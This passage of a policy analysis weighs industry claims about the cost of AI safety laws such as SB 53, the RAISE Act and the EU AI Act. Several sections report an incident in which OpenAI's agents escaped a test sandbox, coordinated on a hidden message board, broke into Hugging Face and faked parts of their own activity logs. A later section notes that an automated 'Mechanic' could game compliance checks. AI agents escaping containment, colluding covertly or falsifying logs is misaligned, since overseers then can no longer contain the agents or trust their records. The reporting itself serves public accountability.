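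The documents show that the company expected such assessments to emphasize costs to business and make it harder for the EU to pass public health laws. In 1997, the campaigners won a change to the EU's treaties that required lawmakers to minimize burdens on businesses. The company then pressed the EU to implement this requirement through a form of assessment that suited the company.

The company's own files are strong evidence of its aims. Its influence on the result is harder to establish, because many governments and companies with no interest in tobacco also wanted fewer burdens.

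Impact assessments can still be useful despite the company's motive. Outsiders could correct the €31 billion estimate for the AI Act only because the Commission's contractors had published their assumptions. But a firm's spending is easier to put in euros than the illnesses and accidents a law prevents, so an assessment that counts only what is easy to price will favor the companies the law covers.

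### What this means for AI forecasts

Almost nobody has measured what an AI safety rule cost after it took effect. Research on other rules can't be used to estimate that cost, because forecast errors vary too much from one rule to the next. For example, it would be arbitrary to divide an AI company's forecast by seven because utilities overestimated costs by that factor in 1989. Most opponents of SB 1047 and the Code of Practice also gave no cost forecast to adjust.

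The reasons behind the errors are more useful than their average size. A forecast deserves more doubt if it assumes that firms will comply in one expensive way when the rule lets them choose how. SB 53, for example, lets developers design their own safety frameworks. It also helps to ask what could make compliance cheaper. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the acid rain program is a poor guide to the cost of climate rules because utilities' costs fell for reasons that don't apply to carbon dioxide.

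Software may make AI safety tests cheaper, as low-sulfur coal made it cheaper for power plants to cut sulfur dioxide emissions. But power plants had to control the same pollutant each year, while developers will have to test more capable models for more dangers, so their total testing costs could rise even if each test costs less.

The GDPR is better evidence for complaints about the EU's high-risk regime than for complaints about frontier rules. The GDPR and the high-risk regime both apply to small companies and can lead a firm to withdraw a product or never launch it, a loss that estimates based on staff hours would miss. SB 53 places no duties on a startup that trains small models, so the GDPR's effect on small firms is weak evidence about that law.

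Agencies often overestimate the benefits of rules, and they could do the same with rules for frontier AI. If developers comply with a safety rule only on paper, it will both cost less and protect the public less than forecast.

To get better evidence, Fraas and colleagues recommend that an agency decide how it will evaluate a rule, and what data it will need, when it adopts the rule, because it is difficult to reconstruct later what firms were doing beforehand. The EU can still do this for its high-risk rules, which start in December 2027. If it records now how many hiring tools are on sale, who makes them and how much those companies spend on testing, researchers could later see how many small companies left the market and how much the others spent to stay.

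## Why do safety advocates also criticise box-ticking?

Safety advocates criticise box-ticking because a company can use documents to look careful while doing little to prevent a disaster. Industry critics agree, but conclude that lawmakers should demand fewer documents, while advocates want lawmakers to also demand proof of results, access for outside evaluators or liability for harm. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 gives some support to both views. Most safety frameworks promise too little for anyone to prove a breach, and California's reporting duty did not cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. But a published framework let a small watchdog challenge OpenAI within about a week of a release.

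### One complaint, two remedies

In his June 2025 article on New York's RAISE Act, Rinehart thought the bill risked putting compliance ahead of safety. He questioned why a developer whose protocols already work should have to keep detailed testing records for five years, and he ended by asking for laws that put "effective risk mitigation over regulatory theater". The Center for American Entrepreneurship attacked Illinois's audit requirement on similar grounds in *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026), arguing that the audits could not be credible because nobody licenses or certifies AI auditors.

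Anthropic's objection to SB 1047 overlapped with the views of both camps. In a July 2024 letter to Senator Wiener, the company argued that developers were still working out the best precautions, so the state should not prescribe them and punish companies before any harm occurred. It wanted companies to be liable for the catastrophes they caused, with the quality of their safety plans counting for or against them. Many safety advocates also favor liability.

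Safety advocates criticise SB 53 for demanding too little. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, who said the law's minimum is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers had traded away safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Winshell added that late amendments had narrowed the group of employees the law protects.

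### When a paper duty has value

Both sides accept that a document doesn't make a model safer by itself, but they disagree about whether it is useful as a public commitment that others can check and enforce.

SB 53 binds large developers to frameworks whose contents they mostly choose themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law trusts companies to design their own precautions because they hold most of the technical expertise, and the government then verifies their claims. The report acknowledges that California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models. CSIS sees a consensus forming around published frameworks, so any weakness in this design matters outside California too.

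The design works only if the framework contains definite commitments, readers can tell when those commitments change, outsiders can find out what the developer did, and officials are willing to act on a breach. Phillips-Robins and Singer warn that without enforcement the state laws could prove "merely symbolic".

Outsiders learn from testing records whether a protocol worked, which answers Rinehart's question about them. OpenAI's agents left each other messages on a hidden board before they broke into Hugging Face. They also faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. OpenAI later wiped the board by accident when it rebuilt a service that the agents had crashed, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). Investigators would have little to work from without such records, even though a duty to preserve them may look like paperwork.

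### Promises that nobody can break

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria based on practice in high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. The benchmark is demanding for a young industry, but a company could reach 54% by combining its competitors' best existing practices. The researchers work for SaferAI, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, but they published the quotations behind their scores.

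The wording of a framework matters more for enforcement than its score. Many frameworks say the developer "may consider" a step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate", and a company can hardly break such a promise. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk the developer would accept in terms an outsider could verify. Commitments can also become vaguer over time. xAI's February 2025 framework committed the company to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but the August version said only that it "may" do so.

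Stelling and colleagues see some value in flexible wording when a company uses its framework to learn and improve, but such wording causes trouble when a law treats the framework as a promise to the public. The expert group whose report shaped SB 53 had already found that much of the industry's transparency was performative, according to a summary on Mondaq.

Illinois's audits will have the same problem. Trade groups called the audits premature because auditors have no agreed methods or safety standards. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) replied that the audits don't begin until 2028 and only check whether a developer follows its own framework, so auditors don't have to agree on what makes a model safe. But it also concluded that vague commitments "cannot be meaningfully audited". A competent auditor could therefore certify a company that had promised almost nothing. Anthropic's framework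 already provides for outside reviews about once a year, but limits them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

SB 53 could even encourage developers to write vague safety frameworks. Large developers face penalties for violating their own frameworks, so every specific promise adds a legal risk that a vague one doesn't.

### Changes that readers can't see

A promise is also worth less if the developer can quietly change it. SB 53 requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks with the companies' own accounts of the changes. The eight revisions that came with an account contained 392 material changes in total.

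The companies clearly identified about 36% of these changes, mentioned only the general topic of another 34% and left out the remaining 30%. Across all twelve revisions that Zhu traced, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones.

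Google DeepMind, for instance, changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It deleted the example of a doubling in speed and replaced the baseline years 2020–2024 with "historical rates". Its announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

Companies failed to clearly identify 60% of the changes in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after it. The share of changes that weakened a commitment fell slightly, from 78% to 72%. Eight revisions are too few to show what effect the law had, but there is no sign that it made companies more open, or that the threat of fines made them weaken their commitments faster. xAI made 44 material changes between December 2025 and June 2026 without publishing any account of them. Zhu does not call this a breach, and SB 53 leaves "material modification" undefined.

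Zhu designed the coding scheme and settled the disputed cases, and all the other coders were language models, so independent researchers should repeat the work. Two other models coded a sample and produced similar overall results.

Zhu proposes another documentation requirement, a list of every material change that shows whether each one strengthens or weakens the commitment. Anthropic's largest revision contained 86 material changes. If listing each took half an hour, the work would cost about $6,500 at $150 an hour. That is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue, and the list would make the framework much easier to check. A company could still comply only in form, by marking every edit and leaving readers to find the ones that matter.

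### The first alleged breach of SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI wrote in the model's safety report that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "High" threshold for cybersecurity, but was treating it as if it had. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against deception and sabotage by High models, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI had not put these in place.

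OpenAI replied that it was complying with the law, Nolan reported. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, as it had explained in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for such independence and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous work, and that the company should have clarified any ambiguity before the release.

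The dispute supports the industry's complaint in one respect: if OpenAI's reading is correct, the public could not have known from the framework alone what the company had promised. But a nonprofit with no access to OpenAI's systems could make a specific legal accusation by comparing two public documents. Before 2026, breaking the same promise would mainly have damaged OpenAI's reputation. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

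Enforcement in such a case could also backfire. OpenAI applied the High label as a precaution, and a fine based on that label would give developers a reason to be less cautious when they are unsure how to classify a model.

### An incident below the threshold

The break-in at Hugging Face tested a different part of SB 53. In August a state official told lawmakers that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting to the state, according to Mission Local. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI could therefore have met the reporting duty without telling the state anything. It disclosed the incident voluntarily, days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

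Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". An official count of incident reports can't settle that, because companies that ignore the law and companies with nothing to report both file none.

OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate only 18 days of activity, although it had detected irregularities weeks earlier. The groups also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had responded. Safety advocates want a legal right of access because a company that grants access voluntarily can also set its terms.

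Officials also used powers outside the reporting duty. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation. A multistate letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026) faulted OpenAI for failing to confirm that its testing environment was isolated. Not For Private Gain points out that state attorneys general had already secured commitments from OpenAI on this kind of safety decision.

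Wiener argues that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill would at least have required a yearly audit from January 2026. An auditor might not have found the unknown software flaw that let the agents out, but could have asked how OpenAI knew that its test environment was sealed.

Some evidence also suggests that written thresholds affect conduct. Fortune (2026) reported that in August OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks and that the company had paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls. This is OpenAI's own account, given within weeks of the break-in, when it was under heavy scrutiny. On the other hand, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development at certain danger levels, according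 to KQED.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has since asked the state to strengthen it. OpenAI is under investigation and has reason to look cooperative, but its request is some evidence against the view that such laws only produce documents.

### Detailed rules and broad standards

Lawmakers who want to avoid empty documents must decide how much detail to put in the law. A detailed rule lists the steps a developer must take. A broad standard requires a result or a level of care, and a regulator or court later decides whether the developer met it. SB 53 instead holds developers to plans they write themselves. The table applies each approach to the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, using invented wording for the duties.

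| Approach | Duty | What a developer may object to | How it could comply only on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed rule | Run five named tests before release | The tests are outdated or don't suit the model | Tune the model to pass those five tests |
| Broad standard | Take reasonable care to prevent an attack | It can't tell how much testing is enough | Compile a long file listing every conceivable risk |
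| Developer's own plan | Publish a testing plan and follow it | Competitors that promise less face less legal risk | Promise very little |

Detailed rules are easy to follow and to check, but they go out of date and companies can design around them. For example, Yew and colleagues write that when the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create plants with similar traits that the rules didn't cover. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. AEI is also Rinehart's institute, but this position is compatible with Rinehart's criticism, because that was aimed at New York's stricter original bill.

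*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to question product design rules in fields such as energy and transport. Critics thought the rules did not encourage developers to assess the safety of their systems as a whole. Several industries moved from detailed rules toward broader standards and adopted safety cases, in which a developer argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them, so a list of completed steps is not enough.

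But a safety case is still a document, and critics say it can create false confidence because it is hard to write well and hard to review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Their example for AI limits the chance that a system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths to one in 10 million per year. No practical amount of testing could confirm such a small probability, so the result would depend on the reviewers' skill and independence.

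Companies can object to both detailed rules and broad standards without contradicting themselves. Detailed rules can force them to spend money on steps that don't suit their models, while broad standards leave them unsure how much is enough. Rinehart, for example, objected to both the five-year record-keeping rule and the test of "unreasonable" risk in a single bill. Lawmakers usually can't fix both problems with the same amendment, because adding detail reduces flexibility as well as uncertainty. Europe has compromised by pairing the AI Act's broad duties with the more detailed but voluntary Code of Practice.

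### When AI does the compliance work

AI could take over much of the paperwork. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* proposes an "Inspector" program that would check whether an AI system meets the law, and a "Mechanic" program that would alter the system's data, code, model or documents until it passed. Automated checks could run continuously, so a developer might catch a violation before it caused harm. Cheaper compliance would also help small companies most.

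The savings would mostly be in administrative costs. In the earlier example of a developer that must publish a framework, report incidents and wait for test results, if AI cut the staff time spent on documents by 90%, the rule would cost about $221,000 less. That is about a fifth of the rule's roughly $1 million cost excluding the delay, but only 0.2% of its $101 million cost including the delay. The developer would still have to pay for computing and outside testers, fix any dangers they found and hold back the model until testing finished.

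Automation would also make it cheaper to produce safety documents without doing the safety work. The developer in that example spends $180,000 of staff time on its framework and $1.5 million on safety tests. Both figures include work it would do without the rule. A dishonest competitor could skip the tests, but would still need skilled people to write convincing documents. If AI could write them for a few thousand dollars, a detailed and consistent report would no longer be even weak evidence that someone had done the work.

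The Inspector could approve a system that broke the law if a developer left out an important fact. The proposal therefore requires complete, current and verifiable data, but describes verifying information without direct access to its source as still an open problem. In the Hugging Face incident, an Inspector reading the agents' activity logs would have relied on records that the agents had partly faked. The Mechanic, which keeps changing a system until a checker approves, may also find changes that satisfy the checker without making the system safer.

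AI also makes it faster to check documents. Zhu used a Claude model for the first pass through 710 commitments, which would take human readers many hours. A watchdog or a small state office could use the same method to compare each new framework with the last one. The models were good at spotting material changes but less reliable at judging whether a company had properly announced them, so a person would still need to review the results. This method can find a weakened promise in a public document, but officials need the original test records or an evaluator with access to the model to learn whether a developer ran the tests the document describes.

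## How can evidence of burden be told from lobbying?

Companies hold most of the data on what AI safety rules cost, and they gain when lawmakers believe the cost is high. This incentive is a reason to check their figures, but it doesn't make the figures wrong. A developer that says a safety test takes six weeks may be exaggerating, but it may also be the only party that has run the test.

Supporters of rules have interests too. Firms that sell audits gain from a law that requires audits, and politicians have reason to describe their bills as cheap. Critics also accuse large laboratories of seeking rules that hold back their rivals. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, argues that Anthropic wants to keep control of regulation, and cites the bill the company promoted in Congress.

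A statement is strong evidence only if the speaker would rarely make it when it was false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company calls a rule too expensive 95% of the time when it is, and 90% of the time when it isn't. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the rule was too expensive should move only to 51% after hearing the complaint. Suppose also that a company opposed to a rule admits that the rule is cheap 60% of the time when it is, and 5% of the time when it isn't. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the rule was cheap should move to 92% after hearing the admission.

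Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, had good reason to defend state laws. Yet he conceded in an interview for Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone* that it would be bad if fifty states had fifty different rules forever. His concession is better evidence for the patchwork argument than the same statement from a trade group.

Most claims about burden come from people who would make them either way, so analysts need something else to check. Seven questions help:

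1. Does the firm or person said to suffer fall under the rule?
2. Can someone else rebuild the figure from its parts?
3. Does the figure leave out work that firms would do anyway?
4. Which kind of cost does the claim concern?
5. Does the proposed remedy fit the complaint?
6. Does opposition ease when lawmakers cut the burden?
7. Does the company tell investors the same thing as legislators?

### Coverage and arithmetic

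It makes sense to check first whether the rule covers the firm in the complaint, because this takes only its text. The analyst finds the version in force when the critic spoke and compares its thresholds with the firm. Even some large developers accept that startups should be exempt. Anthropic, for example, recommended that a transparency law apply only to established frontier developers, to avoid burdening smaller ones. If a law has such a threshold, a group representing startups has to explain how the law raises their costs.

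A rule can sometimes affect firms it doesn't cover, as when a developer withholds an open model or a large customer passes on its legal duties by contract. A claim that the rule burdens such firms can therefore be true, but whoever makes it should be able to name the model or produce the contract.

To recalculate a cost figure, an analyst lists each quantity and price, notes whether it is a yearly or one-time cost and whether it applies to a firm or a product, and redoes the sum. The analyst then changes the least certain input to see whether the conclusion still holds. The €31 billion forecast for the EU's AI Act does not hold, because it falls by nine-tenths if only a tenth of AI systems are high-risk. The Future Society's conclusion about the largest developers is more robust, because its cost estimate would have to be 14 times too low before compliance reached 1% of their investment.

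Checking whether a burden claim includes itemized costs can mislead in both directions. Will Rinehart got detailed, itemized estimates for a California bill from four language models, and the highest was 13 times the lowest. A real burden may also lack a figure. A company that abandons a product has no invoice for lost sales, and a five-person firm can't pay an analyst to estimate the cost of its lost time. A claim without a figure is unproven rather than false, and it is sensible to ask the company for records.

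Subtracting the business-as-usual share of a compliance cost leaves only the cost of the extra work, but that share can change. In the earlier worked example, the developer would do two-thirds of its $1.5 million of safety tests anyway, so the rule costs it $500,000. If competition later pushed it to cut its voluntary testing to one-third, the same rule would cost $1 million. The rule would also prevent twice as large a cut in testing, so its benefit would rise too.

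If firms adopt a practice early to prepare for a rule, an analyst who counts the practice as voluntary will underestimate both the rule's cost and its effect.

### Matching the cost to the remedy

"Burden" can mean forms, lawyers, extra tests or a late release, so lawmakers can't tell from the word alone which of these to reduce. Asking a company to split its cost estimate into administrative, uncertainty and substantive costs often changes the argument. For example, a company that complains about paperwork may find that most of its cost comes from waiting for test results.

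The categories overlap. A vague duty leads a cautious company to run extra tests, and its accountants will record those as testing costs even though clearer wording would have made them unnecessary. This makes it hard to divide the 400 staff-days PerceptIn spent on a pilot program for self-driving vehicles.

The remedy a company asks for is often more informative than its complaint. Templates, guidance and shared forms solve most problems with unclear or duplicate paperwork, so a company that turns them down and asks for repeal probably objects to the duty itself. It may have good reasons, but it should openly present them as reasons to oppose the policy.

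A group's final letter before a vote is usually a better guide to what it will accept than its opening demands, because lobbyists often ask for more than they expect to get. A demand for delay or repeal can also be reasonable when the milder remedy has already failed. European companies, for example, had waited for technical standards that the standards bodies did not deliver on time, so telling them to wait again for guidance would not have answered their complaint.

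### Opposition after the burden falls

If cost is the real objection, a cheaper rule should meet less resistance. Anthropic's objections to SB 1047 eased in this way after the bill was amended in August 2024. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that the company told Governor Newsom the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it was "not certain of this" and still found parts of the bill concerning or ambiguous.

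Bores told Tech Brew that he sent a draft of the RAISE Act to all the major developers in August 2024 and received their proposed changes, then did the same with a second draft in December. Lawmakers published the bill in March 2025 and amended it in May and June. Venture-capital firms and industry groups were still lobbying against it that November. Bores attributed the opposition to people "ideologically opposed to any regulation whatsoever", though he also listed some venture firms and New York startups among the bill's supporters.

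This account comes from the bill's author, and it doesn't show which of the developers' requests he accepted. If lawmakers changed details that nobody objected to and kept the expensive duties, continued opposition would be consistent with a real burden. Governor Hochul later removed the deployment ban and the yearly audit, which suggests that opponents had objections the earlier amendments had not addressed.

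A company may also stop objecting to a rule because it has lost, even if the burden hasn't changed. Mistral's chief executive may have done so when the company agreed to sign the EU's Code of Practice a week after he asked for a two-year pause. Other companies keep objecting to a lighter rule for reasons unrelated to its cost, such as a belief that Congress should regulate AI instead of the states. When lawmakers change several things at once, as they did with SB 53, nobody can tell which change won a company over.

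### What companies tell investors

If a developer that is publicly traded in the United States tells lawmakers that a rule would cripple it, the same danger should appear in its filings to investors. Those filings must disclose material risks to the business and any material effect that complying with government regulation has on capital spending, earnings and competitive position. Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Investors can sue over a misleading filing, while an exaggerated letter to a governor carries much less legal risk.

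#### Anthropic

The most useful filing so far is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages cover risks, so the company had plenty of room to describe the cost of safety rules.

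In passages that Lansing quotes, Anthropic warns investors that the rules it supports "could increase our compliance burdens" and slow its growth relative to competitors. It adds that measures like those it advocates could affect how and when it develops and releases models. It also complains that regulators have used its disclosures to justify treating it more strictly than less transparent rivals. Zhou (2026) reports in *The China Clause* that Anthropic also warns that tighter rules in Western countries could let competitors in less-regulated regions move faster, an argument that opponents of regulation often make to legislators.

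None of these passages puts a sum on the cost or calls it material. The disputes that Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, lists from the filing are about other things:

- a court case over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk
- the possible return of export controls
- an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission
- the White House's framework for AI models before their release
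- possible antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom.

Disputes like these can directly reduce a company's sales. Nolan reports a warning in the filing that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases. Stanciuc's list includes no state safety laws.

Anthropic is so large that paperwork would hardly matter to its investors. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Even if outside lawyers did all the first-year work in the highest estimate for the original RAISE bill, their $2.8 million fee would equal about 22 minutes of that revenue. But if a new model would have raised sales by a tenth, delaying it for a month would cost about $560 million in revenue. Anthropic's warning about the timing of its releases therefore concerns the one cost that investors would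 notice.

Anthropic's statements to lawmakers are fairly consistent with the filing, though the filing puts more emphasis on slower growth. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 while arguing that federal law would be better than a patchwork of state rules. It also told California lawmakers that the bill would formalize Anthropic's existing practices, which implies a small extra cost. Both accounts can be true, because SB 53 adds little to Anthropic's work, while the industry-wide limits Anthropic wants on using AI to speed up AI research could add a lot.

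Anthropic's warning that rules could slow its growth relative to competitors is weak evidence against the accusation that it wants rules in order to hold back its rivals. A risk section lists dangers, so a company that expected to gain from a rule would have no reason to mention the gain there.

The filing also covers the harm that safety rules are meant to prevent. Anthropic tells investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than the whole insurance industry can cover, Nolan reports. A company that gives lawmakers only the cost of a rule would leave out a risk that its own lawyers thought investors should know about.

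#### Listed developers

Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors in its annual report for 2025 that the costs of complying with new digital laws "are high and are likely to increase". It attributes this partly to laws that differ and sometimes conflict. The statement covers privacy, competition and online content as well as AI. Alphabet then names California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as laws that impose safety and reporting duties on frontier developers, but in that discussion it gives no cost for either and does not call their cost material. Elsewhere it lists increasing regulation as one pressure on its profit margins, along with competition and its spending on technical infrastructure.

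Google's public complaints about the EU's Code of Practice, such as slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets, were more specific than the paragraph on AI laws in Alphabet's later annual report, which mentions penalties and regulatory action instead. That doesn't contradict the complaints, and a company of Alphabet's size may regard those problems as too small for an annual report.

In January 2025, Meta told investors it expected total expenses of $114 billion to $119 billion for the year, with infrastructure as the largest source of growth. Regulation and compliance was one of five areas in which it planned to hire technical staff. The forecast gives a rough sense of proportion, but it covers all regulation and came months before Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, so it includes no figure for that decision.

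#### Limits of the comparison

Companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate problems when they report to investors. A long list of vague warnings protects them from lawsuits, so a risk may appear in a filing even if nobody at the company worries about it. They also want a high share price, so they have a reason to play down expensive commitments. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing this way, arguing that the company plays down both the danger of AI and its willingness to accept real costs for safety.

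The comparison also leaves out the startups, venture-capital firms, think tanks and trade groups that made the boldest claims, because they don't file annual reports with a section on regulation. A cost that Alphabet can ignore could close a small company without appearing in any securities filing.

### Money spent on influence

In November 2025, investors and AI companies were funding a $100 million super PAC called Leading the Future, Tech Brew reported. Super PACs are American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's first target was Bores, who was running for Congress. The $100 million figure predates most of the 2026 campaign, so it isn't the total the group raised or spent.

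On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The company told investors in its filing that it expects to keep supporting political organizations.

The technology industry spends €151 million a year on lobbying the EU, up from €113 million in 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. That total covers all digital policy, including privacy and competition law, and the share spent on AI safety rules is unknown.

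Spending on this scale hints at the backers' motives. Leading the Future's $100 million is about 36 times the highest estimate of what one developer would pay lawyers in the first year of the original RAISE bill, which would be a bad bargain for backers who wanted only to avoid the paperwork. They may have feared delayed releases, liability or stricter future laws, or opposed regulation on principle. The sums aren't strictly comparable, because many donors share the cost of the fund and it works on AI policy in many places at once.

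Well-funded lobbying does not always succeed. A coalition of technology companies, backed by the White House's AI adviser, failed to get a block on state AI laws into the 2025 defense bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

Internal documents are better evidence of motive than lobbying budgets are. The two campaign groups quote a court document in which Google described itself as "successful in slowing down and delaying" a European privacy law. A company that writes this wants delay for its own sake, so outsiders should look more closely at its next request for extra time. But the document doesn't show whether the privacy law was too expensive, which depends on the law's text and on figures that others can check.

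### Five claims scored

The table applies the seven questions to five claims from the debate. A dash means the question doesn't apply or there is no evidence yet.

| Question | The AI Act will cost €31 billion | SB 1047 could jail developers for failing to foresee misuse | The RAISE Act will drive out startups | Late EU standards raise costs | Fifty state laws conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
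| Does the victim fall under the rule? | Mostly no | Partly: officers of large developers | No, with almost no exceptions | Yes | Partly: three frontier laws, more on hiring tools |
| Can others rebuild the figure? | Yes | No figure | No figure | Partly | No figure |
| Does it leave out work firms would do anyway? | No | – | No | Yes | No |
| Is the kind of cost clear? | Partly | Yes: criminal liability | Partly | Yes: legal uncertainty | Partly |
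| Does the remedy fit? | – | Partly: one clause needed changing | No: critics asked for a veto | Mostly | Only if a federal duty replaces the state ones |
| Did opposition ease? | – | Partly | No | – | – |
| Do investors hear the same? | – | – | – | – | Partly: Alphabet, about all digital laws |
| Verdict | Greatly exaggerated | False | False | True, but the size is uncertain | Weak for frontier safety, stronger for automated decisions |

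The questions don't carry equal weight, so adding up the answers would be a mistake. The €31 billion forecast is the easiest of the five to reproduce, but it still fails the question about coverage. Critics could at least correct it, which they can't do with a claim that a bill will "crush" startups.

The claim about jail was false, but the narrower complaint about what an officer would have to swear to was legitimate, and lawmakers responded by replacing the perjury clause.

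The complaint about late standards holds up on the most important questions, because the affected companies do fall under the high-risk rules and giving them more time is a reasonable response to the delay. The evidence for the size of the cost is weaker, since the Commission's 34% estimate probably rests on about 15 answers. A reader can therefore accept that the burden was real without accepting the claimed savings.

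Whether the complaint about state laws is justified depends on which laws the speaker means. Alphabet's warning to investors about conflicting laws and Bores's concession give some support to the general complaint, but the three frontier laws mostly match.

### Records that would settle the disputes

Most of these arguments continue because no official body collects what compliance costs. A regulator could ask each covered developer for a short yearly return with a few items:

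- staff hours on each duty, with the hours spent on the same work in the year before the duty began
- payments to outside lawyers, auditors and evaluators, listed separately
- the date each model was ready for release apart from its safety tests, the date the tests ended and the date of release
- the number of incident reports filed only as a precaution
- any product or model the company withheld because of the rule, with a document from the time that gives the reason.

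The dates would help most, because they would replace guesses about the largest cost.

Baseline costs have to be measured before the rules take effect. New York's law applies from January 2027, which leaves little time to do that there, but Illinois's audits start a year later. New York's new office might be able to ask for cost data through its own rules. In Europe, the AI Office already sends developers formal requests for information and could add questions about hours and fees to the next round.

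The return would itself be a burden, though a small one. If a dozen developers each spent 40 hours on it, at $150 an hour, the total would be $72,000 a year. Companies would object more strongly to the loss of secrecy. So few firms fall under the frontier rules that a published average could let one developer work out a rival's spending. A statistics agency could hold the individual returns, publish only ranges, and let outside researchers check the calculations under a duty of confidentiality.

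Developers would still have a reason to inflate the hours they report, so officials should check a random sample of returns against payroll records and invoices, and penalize deliberate falsehoods. For the high-risk rules, which may cover thousands of firms, a random sample would be better than a survey of volunteers. It should also include firms that left the market, since the companies a rule hurt most may be among them.
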